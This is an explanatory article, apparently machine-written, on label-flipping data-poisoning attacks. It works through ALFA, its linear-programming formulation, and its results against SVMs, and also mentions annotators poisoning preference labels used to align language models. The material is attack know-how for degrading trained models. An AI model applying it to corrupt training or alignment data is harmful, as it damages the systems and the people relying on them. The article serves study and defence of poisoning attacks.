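# Choosing which training labels to flip: linear-programming attacks on linear and cross-entropy classifiers

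## The attacker's problem and the tools needed to state it

In a label-flipping attack, an attacker changes only the labels of some training examples to harm the model trained on them. This is a form of data poisoning, the term for attacks on a model through its training data. The attacker usually has a budget, which is the maximum number of labels they can change, so the main question is which labels to flip.

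Finding the best set of labels to flip is infeasible except on tiny datasets. One family of methods instead finds a good set by alternating between retraining the model on the current labels and choosing the flips again by solving a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) introduced this method as ALFA. *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) adapted it, as FALFA, to cross-entropy, the loss function used by most neural classifiers.

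### Labels, classifiers and losses

Supervised learning starts from n examples. Example i has features xᵢ, the numbers that describe it, and a label yᵢ, the recorded answer. In a spam filter, the features might be the number of links in an email and whether the recipient knows the sender, and the label is "spam" or "not spam". ALFA and FALFA attack classifiers with two classes, positive and negative.

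A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant: f(x) = w·x + b. It predicts the positive class if f(x) is zero or more, and the negative class otherwise. Suppose training has produced the spam filter f(x) = 0.5 × (links) − 2 × (known sender) − 1, where "known sender" is 1 or 0. An e-mail from a stranger then scores 2 if it has six links and 0.5 if it has three. Both are classified as spam, the first by a wider margin.

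Training means choosing w and b to make a loss small over the training set, the loss being a number for how badly the output fits the label. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, with labels −1 and +1:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y f(x))

The hinge loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size, and it grows linearly as the score moves from there towards the wrong side. The six-link e-mail, correctly labelled +1, has a loss of max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. If its label is flipped to −1 and the classifier stays the same, the loss becomes max(0, 1 + 2) = 3. Flipping the three-link e-mail's label raises its loss only from 0.5 to 1.5, so a flip raises the loss most where the classifier was most confident. SVM training also penalises large weights, to discourage a boundary that follows every stray point. With a kernel (a function that compares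 pairs of examples), an SVM can also produce curved boundaries.

A neural classifier puts the features through several layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear function between layers. For two classes the last layer can produce two numbers, a₀ and a₁, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The probability of the positive class is

p = exp(a₁) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁))

It is often handier to work with the score s = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the positive class. With a two-output softmax the score is simply a₁ − a₀, and it is above zero exactly when p is above one half. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so there s = w·x + b. Both models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, with labels 0 and 1 and natural logarithms:

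cross-entropy loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Suppose the network's outputs for an e-mail are a₀ = 0.4 and a₁ = 2.6. The score s is then 2.2, and p is about 0.90. The loss is about 0.105 with the label 1 and about 2.305 with the label flipped to 0, so the flip increases the loss by 2.2, which is the score. The loss at label 0 minus the loss at label 1 is always log p − log(1 − p), which equals s. Flipping from 0 to 1 therefore changes the loss by −s. The hinge loss has no such simple rule because it has a kink where it reaches zero.

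### What the attacker knows and may change

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) sets out the usual threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker wants to maximise classification error and knows the training data and the learning algorithm. The attacker can flip the labels of at most L training examples but cannot change their features, and every flip counts equally towards this budget. Chang and colleagues describe much the same attacker, but express the budget as a fraction ε of the n training examples, so that L = nε. They add that the attacker cannot interfere with the training procedure or control the data the model is used on. The attack's success is therefore measured by the error on clean test data, meaning correctly labelled examples that were not used in training.

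In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks with this goal as availability attacks, which degrade a model on all inputs and so make it useless. NIST notes that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals such an attack because the drop is large, but the defender needs some trustworthy labels to measure accuracy against. Chang and colleagues point out that checking labels on tabular data takes expertise. Anyone can see that a picture of a cat has been mislabelled as a dog, but few people can spot a wrong label on a row of laboratory measurements.

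Label flipping resembles three other problems. Random label noise also changes labels, but nobody chooses which ones. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds new training examples and chooses their features. A backdoor attack teaches the model to react to a trigger. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, the attacker sets a few features to an extreme value in some rows and labels those rows "benign", so that malicious rows with the same values later pass as benign.

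The literature blurs the boundary between flipping labels and inserting examples. NIST's use of "label flipping" includes newly generated examples with wrong labels, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested a version of ALFA that added mislabelled real e-mails to the training set. Additions equal to 3% of the data raised test error by only 2%, and the paper concluded that an attacker who controls only labels has little power compared with one who also controls features. This shows that being unable to change features is a real handicap, but it does not settle how weak flipping is in general, because the test used one dataset, a small budget and a defence that restricted which points the attacker could use.

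Many people can write labels for systems they do not own. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had in mind crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many workers label data quickly under limited quality control. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues add systems that turn user feedback into labels. Anyone with an account on a collaborative spam filter can mark messages, and PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, asked its users to validate its decisions. They also include "crowdturfing" websites, which recruit workers for spam campaigns. Researchers train detectors on data from these sites, and the sites' administrators can pollute that data.

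Language models have increased the number of people who could flip training labels. Developers tune these models partly on preference labels, which record which of two answers a person liked better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a malicious annotator who can reverse the preference but cannot change the question or the answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works under the same restriction and points out that it makes the attack harder than injecting data, since the attacker cannot create new comparisons. Where a developer trains on user feedback, ordinary users can also influence some of the labels. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) relies only on such feedback, although its users also write the prompts, which goes beyond flipping labels.

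None of these people quite fits the threat model. An annotator sees the items assigned to them, rarely the whole training set, and may not know which algorithm the developer will run. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) separates write access, the set of labels an attacker can reach, from the budget, the number they may flip. The usual model grants write access to every label and limits only the budget. It also favors the attacker by giving every flip the same cost. On a fixed classifier, flipping the labels of clear-cut examples raises the loss most, but a reviewer would probably notice those flips first. The formulation by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert allows each label its own cost or risk, but in their experiments every cost is 1.

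How much knowledge a label-flipping attack needs depends on how the attacker chooses the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls label flipping typically white-box (requiring full knowledge of the system) because the attacker needs access to the labels. NIST lists it as a simple black-box strategy, one that needs little or no knowledge. They differ mostly in terminology. Flipping labels at random requires access to them but no knowledge of the system, while choosing the most harmful ones by optimisation may, as NIST also says, require white-box access to the model and the data. NIST calls the white-box assumptions very strong but defends them as a way to test a system against the worst case. An attacker's lack of knowledge only partly protects a system, because the attacker can work out the changes on a stand-in model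 and hope that the damage carries over to the real one. This is the most popular approach when knowledge is incomplete.

### One optimisation inside another

Let zᵢ be a flip variable, equal to 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 if not. With labels −1 and +1 the label after the attack is y'ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ). Call the classifier trained on the original labels the clean model, f, and the one trained on the labels after flipping the tainted model, f'. Writing ℓ for the loss, the attacker wants to

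maximise over z: the sum of ℓ(f'(x), y) over the clean test examples,

where f' is the model that minimises [penalty on f + the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), y'ᵢ) over the training set],

with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ L and every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation among its constraints. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses which labels to flip so that the trained model generalises badly. In the inner problem, the victim trains on those labels, trying to get a model that generalises well. The attacker chooses the flips before training, so they have to predict how the flips will change the model.

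Researchers make two substitutions when they use this formula. They replace the error rate, which the attacker cares about, with the loss, because the error rate changes in jumps. The attacker also has no test set, so Xiao, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker measure the damage on the training examples with their original labels. Chang and colleagues state the assumption behind this, that training and test data come from the same distribution.

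The difficulty is f', because every flip changes the inner problem and can shift its whole solution. A logistic regression with no features, only the constant b, shows this. Trained without a penalty on six positive and three negative examples, it assigns every input the share of positives, p = 6/9, which corresponds to a score of 0.69. Flipping one positive label lowers the share to 5/9 and every score to 0.22. Flipping a second lowers the share to 4/9 and every score to −0.22, so every prediction switches to negative. On test data with the same two-to-one mix, the error rate is 33% before the attack and after one flip, and 67% after two.

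An attacker who tried each flip alone and judged it by the error rate would conclude that none was worth making. With real features, the scores do not all move by the same amount, but the mechanism is similar. The examples share one set of weights, and a flipped label can change those weights, so the value of a second flip depends on the first. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert conclude that a greedy attacker who picks flips by looking only at the current classifier will do poorly, and that finding the optimum essentially means evaluating every combination of flips.

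There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and testing each one requires training a separate SVM. Researchers who tried this stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Even at a billion trained models per second, the search would take over 200 trillion years. A smarter search may skip many combinations, but no known method avoids this difficulty in general, because even the simplest linear bilevel problems are NP-hard.

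### Linear programmes, vertices and relaxation

The retraining causes most of this difficulty. Hold the model still, and example i contributes

(1 − zᵢ) × (loss with the original label) + zᵢ × (loss with the flipped label)

to the total loss on the flipped labels. Both losses are now fixed numbers, so the total is a linear function of the flip variables: a constant plus a multiple of each. The budget is linear too. Minimising a linear function under linear constraints is a linear programme (LP), and maximising fits the same mould, because it amounts to minimising the negative.

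Go back to the two spam e-mails and the hinge loss. Under the fixed filter, flipping the six-link e-mail adds 3 to the loss and flipping the three-link e-mail adds 1. Suppose the attacker can afford one flip and wants the flipped labels to have the highest loss under this filter. Leaving out the constant, the problem is to

minimise −3z₁ − z₂, with z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0.

The feasible region is the set of points that satisfy all the constraints. Here it is a triangle in the (z₁, z₂) plane, with corners, called vertices, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). MIT's *Graphing the feasible region of a linear program* defines a vertex, in any number of dimensions, as a point of the region that is not the midpoint of two other points in it.

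In a bounded region like this one, some vertex is always optimal. From any interior point, a linear function falls steadily or stays level in some direction, so one can follow that direction to an edge, and then the edge to a vertex, without ever doing worse. The University of Houston's *Math 1313 Section 2.1* adds that if two neighbouring vertices tie, every point on the segment between them is equally good. Here the values at the vertices are 0, −3 and −1, so the best choice is (1, 0), which means flipping the six-link e-mail. With hundreds of variables, listing every vertex is impractical. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs, instead moves from one vertex to a neighbouring one that is no worse, and stops when no neighbour is better.

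The triangle also contains points such as (0.5, 0.5), which would mean flipping half of each label, but a real attacker can only choose 0 or 1 for each. Allowing every value in between is a relaxation, which means replacing a hard problem with an easier one, here by enlarging the set of permitted answers. The relaxed optimum can never be worse than the true one, because every real set of flips is still permitted, but it may contain fractional flips that an attacker can't make.

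In the example, the relaxation had the same optimum as the original problem because all three corners are whole numbers. Suppose instead that flipping the three-link e-mail carries twice the risk of flipping the other, and that the attacker can bear a total risk of 2. The budget becomes z₁ + 2z₂ ≤ 2, with both variables between 0 and 1, and the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The lowest value, −3.5, is at (1, 0.5), which would mean flipping the first label and half of the second. Since a label cannot be half flipped, the attacker can reach only −3, by flipping the first label alone. An attack that relies on relaxation therefore needs either whole-number corners, which equal risks and a whole-number budget provide, or a rounding step at the end.

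## 2011–2012: from heuristic flips to a linear programme for support vector machines

ALFA had one known predecessor. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied an attacker who controls part of an SVM's training data. They used a heuristic to choose which labels to flip, so the chosen set was not guaranteed to be the best one.

### Guided guesses and a corrected kernel

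The heuristic relies on a property of trained SVMs. The score of a new input x is a weighted sum over the training examples,

f(x) = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙyₙK(xₙ, x) + b,

where the kernel K measures how similar two examples are, and training sets each weight αᵢ between zero and a fixed cap. Examples that lie well on the correct side of the boundary get a weight of zero, so deleting them would leave the classifier unchanged. If the attacker flips the label of such an example, its loss becomes large. The retrained SVM will then probably give it a positive weight, and the boundary moves closer to it.

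As Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe the procedure, the attacker first trains an SVM on the clean labels and then computes for every example

αᵢ/cap − 0.1 × (margin under the clean SVM) − 0.1 × (margin under a random SVM).

The margin of an example is yᵢf(xᵢ), which is positive when the classifier classifies the example correctly and grows with its distance from the boundary. The attacker rescales both sets of margins so that the largest is 1, and flips the L labels with the lowest totals. The first two terms favour examples that the clean SVM classifies easily. The random SVM in the third term is a boundary drawn at random, which makes the attacker prefer positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, so that the flips all push the real boundary to rotate the same way. The attacker then retrains on the flipped labels, measures the test error, and repeats this with a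 new random boundary. After a set number of trials, the attacker keeps the flips that gave the highest error.

Biggio and his co-authors concluded that such an attacker can subvert SVM training, although they called their investigation preliminary. The procedure's weakness is that each trial is a fresh guess. The attacker retrains the classifier to see how good a guess was, but doesn't use the retrained classifier to improve the guess.

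The same paper proposed a defence, a simple correction to the kernel matrix (the table of K(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of training examples). One way to derive such a correction is to assume that each label was flipped independently with probability μ. In the kernel form of the training problem, the labels appear in the objective only in the products yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). Random flips multiply the expected value of such a product by (1 − 2μ)² when i and j differ, and leave it unchanged when i = j, because yᵢ² is always 1. Training with these expected values means multiplying every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 for μ = 0.1. This makes the diagonal relatively larger, which spreads the weights αᵢ over more examples, so a single wrong label has less influence. An attacker coordinates the flips, however, which violates the assumption of independence.

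### Turning two opposed problems into one

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced heuristic label flips with an optimisation. The attacker and victim have opposing objectives in this bilevel problem, so the attacker can't simply incorporate the victim's training into their own problem.

The solution was to change what the attacker optimises. The attacker looks for flipped labels that fit the clean classifier f badly and the tainted classifier f' well. Labels that look terribly wrong before the attack should look perfectly right after it. Writing w and w' for the weights of the two classifiers, ‖w‖² for the sum of squared weights, and γ for the importance of the losses relative to the penalty on large weights, the attacker minimises

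[γ × (loss of f' on the flipped labels) + ½‖w'‖²] − [γ × (loss of f on the flipped labels) + ½‖w‖²].

The first bracket is what the victim minimises when training on the flipped labels, and the second doesn't depend on f'. For any given flips, the same f' therefore minimises both the attacker's and the victim's objectives, so the constraint "f' must be the result of training" is unnecessary. Minimising over the flips and the classifier together already produces a trained classifier.

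This surrogate objective can never be positive when f' is fully trained, since the victim could always have kept f. It is zero when the attacker flips nothing. When it is negative, its magnitude is how much the victim gains by retraining on the flipped labels instead of keeping the clean classifier, so the attacker looks for the flips that make this gain largest.

That is related to damage, but it isn't the same thing. If the tainted classifier has zero hinge loss on a flipped label, its score is at least 1 in magnitude on the wrong side, so its loss on the original label is at least 2. For flipped examples, then, a low surrogate does mean errors. For the other examples, fitting the label well also lowers the surrogate, but that is what the victim wants. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert argue that a classifier with a low loss on the flipped set will have a high loss on the original set and hence on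 test data. This holds to the extent that the classifier can't fit the flipped examples without changing its predictions for their neighbours. A flexible enough classifier might fit the flipped points individually and do little harm elsewhere.

### Two copies of every example

The flips still change which labels appear inside the sums, which is awkward for a solver. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert therefore built an expanded data set of 2n points that includes every example with both possible labels in advance. Points 1 to n are the originals, and point i + n has the features of example i with the opposite label. An indicator qᵢ is 1 if point i is in the flipped training set and 0 if it isn't.

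If the training data were only the two spam e-mails, points 1 and 2 would be the e-mails labelled "spam", and points 3 and 4 would be the same e-mails labelled "not spam". Flipping the first e-mail's label means setting q₁ = 0 and q₃ = 1. In general, the flip variable zᵢ equals qᵢ₊ₙ.

Let hᵢ be the hinge loss of point i under the clean classifier, which the attacker computes once, and h'ᵢ its hinge loss under the tainted one. Leaving out the constant ½‖w‖², the problem is to

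minimise γ × [q₁(h'₁ − h₁) + … + q₂ₙ(h'₂ₙ − h₂ₙ)] + ½‖w'‖²

over the indicators and the classifier, subject to

- h'ᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢf'(xᵢ) and h'ᵢ ≥ 0 for all 2n points,
- qᵢ + qᵢ₊ₙ = 1 for every example,
- qₙ₊₁ + … + q₂ₙ ≤ L,
- every qᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The first line expresses the hinge loss through linear constraints. The second makes the attacker use each example exactly once. Without it, the attacker could lower the objective by dropping an example or training on both of its labels, and neither is a label flip. The third limits the number of flips when each counts equally against the budget. Duplicating the examples is convenient but unnecessary, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later used one variable per example.

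### Alternating between the classifier and the labels

The problem is still hard to solve because the indicators must be whole numbers, and integer problems of this kind are NP-hard in general. The objective is also nonlinear, since it multiplies each qᵢ by an unknown loss h'ᵢ.

ALFA deals with the first by relaxation, letting each qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. With q₁ = 0.7 and q₃ = 0.3, for example, the SVM trains on the first e-mail as spam with weight 0.7 and as legitimate with weight 0.3. ALFA deals with the second by solving for one group of unknowns at a time. When the indicators are fixed, the problem is ordinary SVM training with weighted examples. This is a quadratic programme (QP), the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints. When the classifier is fixed, solving for the indicators is a linear programme.

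The complete algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train the clean SVM and compute its loss hᵢ on all 2n points.
2. Set every tainted loss h'ᵢ to zero.
3. Solve the LP to choose the indicators.
4. Solve the QP to retrain the SVM on the chosen labels, and update the tainted losses.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the result stops changing.
6. Sort the indicators of the flipped copies from largest to smallest, and flip labels in that order until the budget runs out.

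Neither step of the loop can raise the objective, because each step minimises it over a set that still includes the previous solution. The attacker can keep the old classifier when retraining with the labels fixed, and can keep the old labels when choosing labels again with the classifier fixed. If the LP solver always returns a vertex, the loop must also end, because there are finitely many vertices and the algorithm can't return to one after the objective has fallen below the best value possible there.

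The first LP is an exception to the guarantee of steady descent, which begins only with the first retraining. Step 2 starts with zero loss on both copies of each example, but no classifier can achieve this because the two hinge losses always add up to at least 2.

Descent doesn't guarantee a good end point either. The relaxed problem is biconvex, meaning that it is convex (free of misleading local minima) in each group of variables while the other stays fixed, but not necessarily in both together. In *Disciplined Biconvex Programming*, Zhu and Boedecker (2025) describe the alternating method as a heuristic that is popular because it works well in practice. In general, it reaches only a partial optimum. For ALFA, that would be a set of labels and a classifier that can't be improved by changing only one of them. Changing both at once might still help, and the point need not even be a local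 minimum. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert call their flips "near-optimal", but they prove no bound, and they had no true optimum to compare with because they had to abandon their exhaustive search.

In step 4, the QP objective gives zero weight to the loss of a point whose indicator is zero, so a solver may return a value larger than the true hinge loss. The next LP would then undervalue that flip. Recomputing all the losses directly from the new classifier avoids this.

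The second concerns step 6. With equal costs and a whole-number budget, rounding only requires reading off the zeros and ones. But the loop printed in the 2012 paper continues as long as the sum of the sorted indicators stays within the budget. The LP solution always meets this condition, so the test never stops the loop. The paper's text describes the intended rule correctly, and the pseudocode by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues flips the L labels with the largest indicators.

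### Why the first round resembles furthest-first flipping

The obvious alternative to ALFA is furthest-first flipping, where the attacker flips the labels of the examples furthest from the clean boundary and never retrains. ALFA's first round does almost the same thing.

Let mᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) be the margin of example i under the clean classifier, measured with its original label. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − mᵢ) with the original label and max(0, 1 + mᵢ) with the flipped one. Flipping therefore raises the loss by

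d(mᵢ) = max(0, 1 + mᵢ) − max(0, 1 − mᵢ).

This equals mᵢ + 1 if the margin is at least 1, 2mᵢ if it lies between −1 and 1, and mᵢ − 1 if it is −1 or less. In all three ranges d increases with the margin, and it is positive only for correctly classified examples.

Now replace qᵢ₊ₙ by zᵢ and qᵢ by 1 − zᵢ in the LP, and drop whatever doesn't depend on zᵢ. With m'ᵢ for the margin under the tainted classifier, still measured with the original label, what remains is to

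minimise the sum of zᵢ × [d(m'ᵢ) − d(mᵢ)], with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ L and every zᵢ between 0 and 1.

In the first round the tainted losses are all zero, so d(m'ᵢ) is zero and each flip contributes −d(mᵢ). For the two spam e-mails this gives −3z₁ − z₂, as before. The solution flips the L examples with the largest positive margins. Since an example's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of w, these are the correctly classified examples furthest from the boundary. The only difference from furthest-first is that ALFA does not flip misclassified examples. An attacker who used distance alone might flip an example far on the wrong side, which would make its label agree with the clean classifier.

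From the second round on, the value of a flip is d(mᵢ) − d(m'ᵢ), which measures how far the previous flips have lowered the example's margin. Suppose the attacker can flip two of three examples, and retraining after the first round changes the margins as follows.

| Example | Clean margin | Value of flip, round 1 | Margin after retraining | Value of flip, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
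| B | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.8 | 4.6 |

In round 1 the attacker flips A and B. The new SVM still classifies A by its original label, perhaps because A has many correctly labelled neighbours, so that flip has achieved little. The boundary has moved past both B and C. In round 2 the attacker restores A's label and flips C instead, which reinforces the boundary's shift. An attacker who stops after one round can't make this correction. Any advantage ALFA has over furthest-first, apart from not flipping the misclassified examples, has to come from these later rounds.

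ALFA's later rounds add little computing time, since it typically converged in 5 to 10 iterations. A MATLAB program without special optimisation took about 3 seconds for 300 training examples. FALFA was later meant to be faster.

### Twenty flips in two dimensions

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with random, nearest-first and furthest-first flipping. Random flipping represents ordinary label noise. Nearest-first flipping changes the labels of the examples closest to the boundary, like a careless annotator who gets the hard cases wrong. Furthest-first flipping imitates a malicious annotator who deliberately mislabels the easy cases. The comparison covered linear SVMs and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which treats two examples as similar only if they are close together.

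The first experiment used artificial data with two features, so that the boundaries could be drawn. In one pattern the classes lay on either side of a line, in the other on either side of a parabola. There were 100 training and 800 test examples, and each strategy flipped 20 labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report these test errors, in per cent:

| Pattern and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
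|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Line, RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabola, linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabola, RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

ALFA did the most damage in every row, but its lead over furthest-first varied a lot. It tripled the error on the parabola with the RBF kernel and added only 6 percentage points on the line. With the linear SVM on the parabola, ALFA turned the boundary by almost 90 degrees. The paper calls nearest-first the least effective strategy and attributes this to the SVM's tolerance of errors near the boundary. But random flipping did slightly less harm in three of the four rows. Each number comes from one trained classifier, so small differences mean little.

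### Ten real data sets

For a more reliable comparison, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used ten data sets from the website of LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library. They drew 200 training and 800 test examples from each, with both classes equally common. Random guessing therefore gives an error of 50%, which they treated as the worst possible outcome for the victim. They tried every budget from 1 to 60 flips and averaged the results over 60 repetitions.

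They also measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the error reached 50%. With 200 training examples, these were the percentages:

| Data set | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
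| connect-4 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| gisette | 47.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| seismic | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
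| Mean | 41.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Nearest-first needed far more flips than the others almost everywhere, 71% of the labels on average for linear SVMs and 63% for RBF SVMs.

Against RBF SVMs, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets, and this held when the experiment was repeated with 100 and with 300 training examples. On five of the data sets, flipping fewer than 10% of 200 labels reduced the classifier to guessing.

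For linear SVMs, the paper also claims that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies, but its results do not support this. In 30 comparisons across three training-set sizes, ALFA needs the fewest flips in 14 and ties with furthest-first in two. Furthest-first needs the fewest in 12, including every comparison on a9a, connect-4 and letter, and random flipping does in two on dna. With 200 training examples, the averages for ALFA and furthest-first are almost identical. By this measure, ALFA's retraining and linear programming gave the attacker almost no advantage over furthest-first, which needs only the clean classifier.

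Xiao, Xiao and Eckert explain why SVMs with an RBF kernel are easier to attack in general, but don't directly explain why the later rounds help so much more with that kernel. The RBF kernel implicitly maps the examples into an infinite-dimensional space, where they lie far apart, so one flipped label can move the boundary a long way. A linear boundary has much less freedom to move. If it can mostly shift or tilt as a whole, the examples furthest from it may already be about as good to flip as any others. That would explain the near-tie, though no experiment in the paper tests it.

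Some of the RBF classifiers were also fragile without an attack. On covtype with 100 training examples, ALFA reached 50% error after flipping 1.4% of the labels, but random flipping needed only 2.5%. A classifier that two or three random mistakes can ruin was probably not much better than guessing. The very low budgets may partly reflect poor tuning, since the experiments used γ = 1 on every data set. If γ is too large for the data, the RBF similarity falls off so quickly with distance that most test examples resemble no training example, and the constant b largely decides their class. A slight surplus of one label could then switch nearly all the predictions to that label, which gives 50% error on balanced data. For RBF classifiers, the percentage of labels ALFA had to flip also rose with the size of the training set. On covtype, it went from 1.4% with 100 examples to 3.9% with 300. For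 linear SVMs the percentage stayed roughly level, so the number of flips grew in proportion to the data.

When error exceeds 50%, which attack is better depends on how success is defined. With many flips, furthest-first pushed the RBF error above 50% on a9a, connect-4 and letter, while ALFA kept it near 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute the difference to ALFA taking the victim's reaction into account. They count it in ALFA's favour because a classifier that is wrong 60% of the time becomes useful again if someone reverses its answers. But the victim would first have to notice that the answers were mostly wrong, and an error of 60% is a better result than 50% by the standard of their own formulation, in which the attacker tries to make the test loss as large as possible.

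In their last experiment, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack the corrected-kernel SVM that Biggio and colleagues had proposed as a defence. They found that the classifier withstood random label noise but still suffered greatly from ALFA. They give no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the correction at least raised the number of flips an attacker needs. ALFA's success is unsurprising if the correction treats flips as random and independent, because each round of ALFA selects flips that reinforce one another.

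## 2014–2018: one variable per label, and rivals that retrain or follow gradients

The 2012 version of ALFA entered every example in its linear programme twice, once with each label. In a paper submitted to *Neurocomputing* in July 2014, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used only one variable per example. They also compared ALFA with three attacks that don't use a linear programme, and ALFA did not always perform best.

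### Half the variables, the same answer

Let kᵢ be the clean classifier's hinge loss on example i if the attacker keeps its label, and rᵢ the loss if the attacker reverses it. Write k'ᵢ and r'ᵢ for the same two losses under the tainted classifier. With both classifiers fixed, the attacker has to

minimise the sum of (1 − zᵢ)(k'ᵢ − kᵢ) + zᵢ(r'ᵢ − rᵢ),

with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ L and every zᵢ between 0 and 1.

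In the paper, qᵢ denotes the flip variable zᵢ. The equations qᵢ + qᵢ₊ₙ = 1 in the older programme determine half of the variables given the other half. Substituting them into the objective gives the new programme, so the two have the same solutions. For 500 examples, this reduces the programme from 1,000 variables and 501 constraints to 500 variables and one constraint, not counting bounds. When Chang and colleagues compared the speed of FALFA and ALFA in 2023, they cited the doubled number of variables as a disadvantage of ALFA, although the new programme had removed the doubling.

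In the new version, the linear programme leaves part of the budget unused when fewer than L flips lower the objective. The published pseudocode still flips L labels, adding labels whose flip variable is zero to make up the number. Some of those flips may help the victim.

### Three attacks without a linear programme

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding the labels that give the retrained SVM the highest loss on the original labels. They present ALFA's surrogate objective as another way to pose this problem, but the two aren't equivalent, because the surrogate leaves out the retrained SVM's loss on the original labels of the flipped examples.

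The attack they call alfa-cr, for "continuous relaxation", pursues the stated goal directly. The attacker lets each label take any value in an interval and changes all the labels a little at a time, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. (The objective also includes the SVM's penalty term, so the attacker gets some credit for large weights, which do no harm in themselves.)

A fractional label means something different here than in ALFA. With a label of 0.5, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − 0.5f(x)), which falls to zero when the score f(x) reaches 2. ALFA would represent the same average label by giving the positive copy of the example a weight of 0.75 and the negative copy 0.25. The two losses are equal for scores between −1 and 1. Above 1, ALFA's loss rises because the positive copy's loss is zero and the negative copy's loss keeps growing.

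To find the right direction, the attacker has to predict how a small change in one label would change the trained SVM. A trained SVM divides the examples into three groups. Examples well on the correct side have a weight αᵢ of zero, examples that violate the margin have the maximum weight, and a few examples exactly on the margin have weights in between. If a label changes so little that no example switches groups, only the constant b and the in-between weights can change. They must change so that those few examples stay exactly on the margin and the products of weight and label still sum to zero. Solving these conditions as a system of linear equations gives the gradient.

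Larger changes do move examples between groups, so the attacker retrains the SVM after every step. At regular intervals the attacker also rounds the labels by returning to the original ones and flipping those that have moved furthest. The first rounding flips one label, the next flips two, and so on until the budget is used up.

The second attack, alfa-tilt, revises the 2011 heuristic. In the earlier version, the attacker kept the random trial with the highest test error. In alfa-tilt, the attacker keeps the trial that turns the separating plane furthest from its clean position, which requires no test data. The reasoning assumes that the examples are spread evenly in all directions around the origin. If both planes also pass through the origin, the two classifiers disagree on a share of the examples equal to the angle between the planes divided by 180 degrees, so a tilt of 45 degrees would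 change a quarter of the predictions.

Real data are rarely so even, and the angle ignores the constant b, so it doesn't change when the boundary shifts without turning. The paper's formula also mistakenly maximises the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest tilt, although the stated aim is to find the largest.

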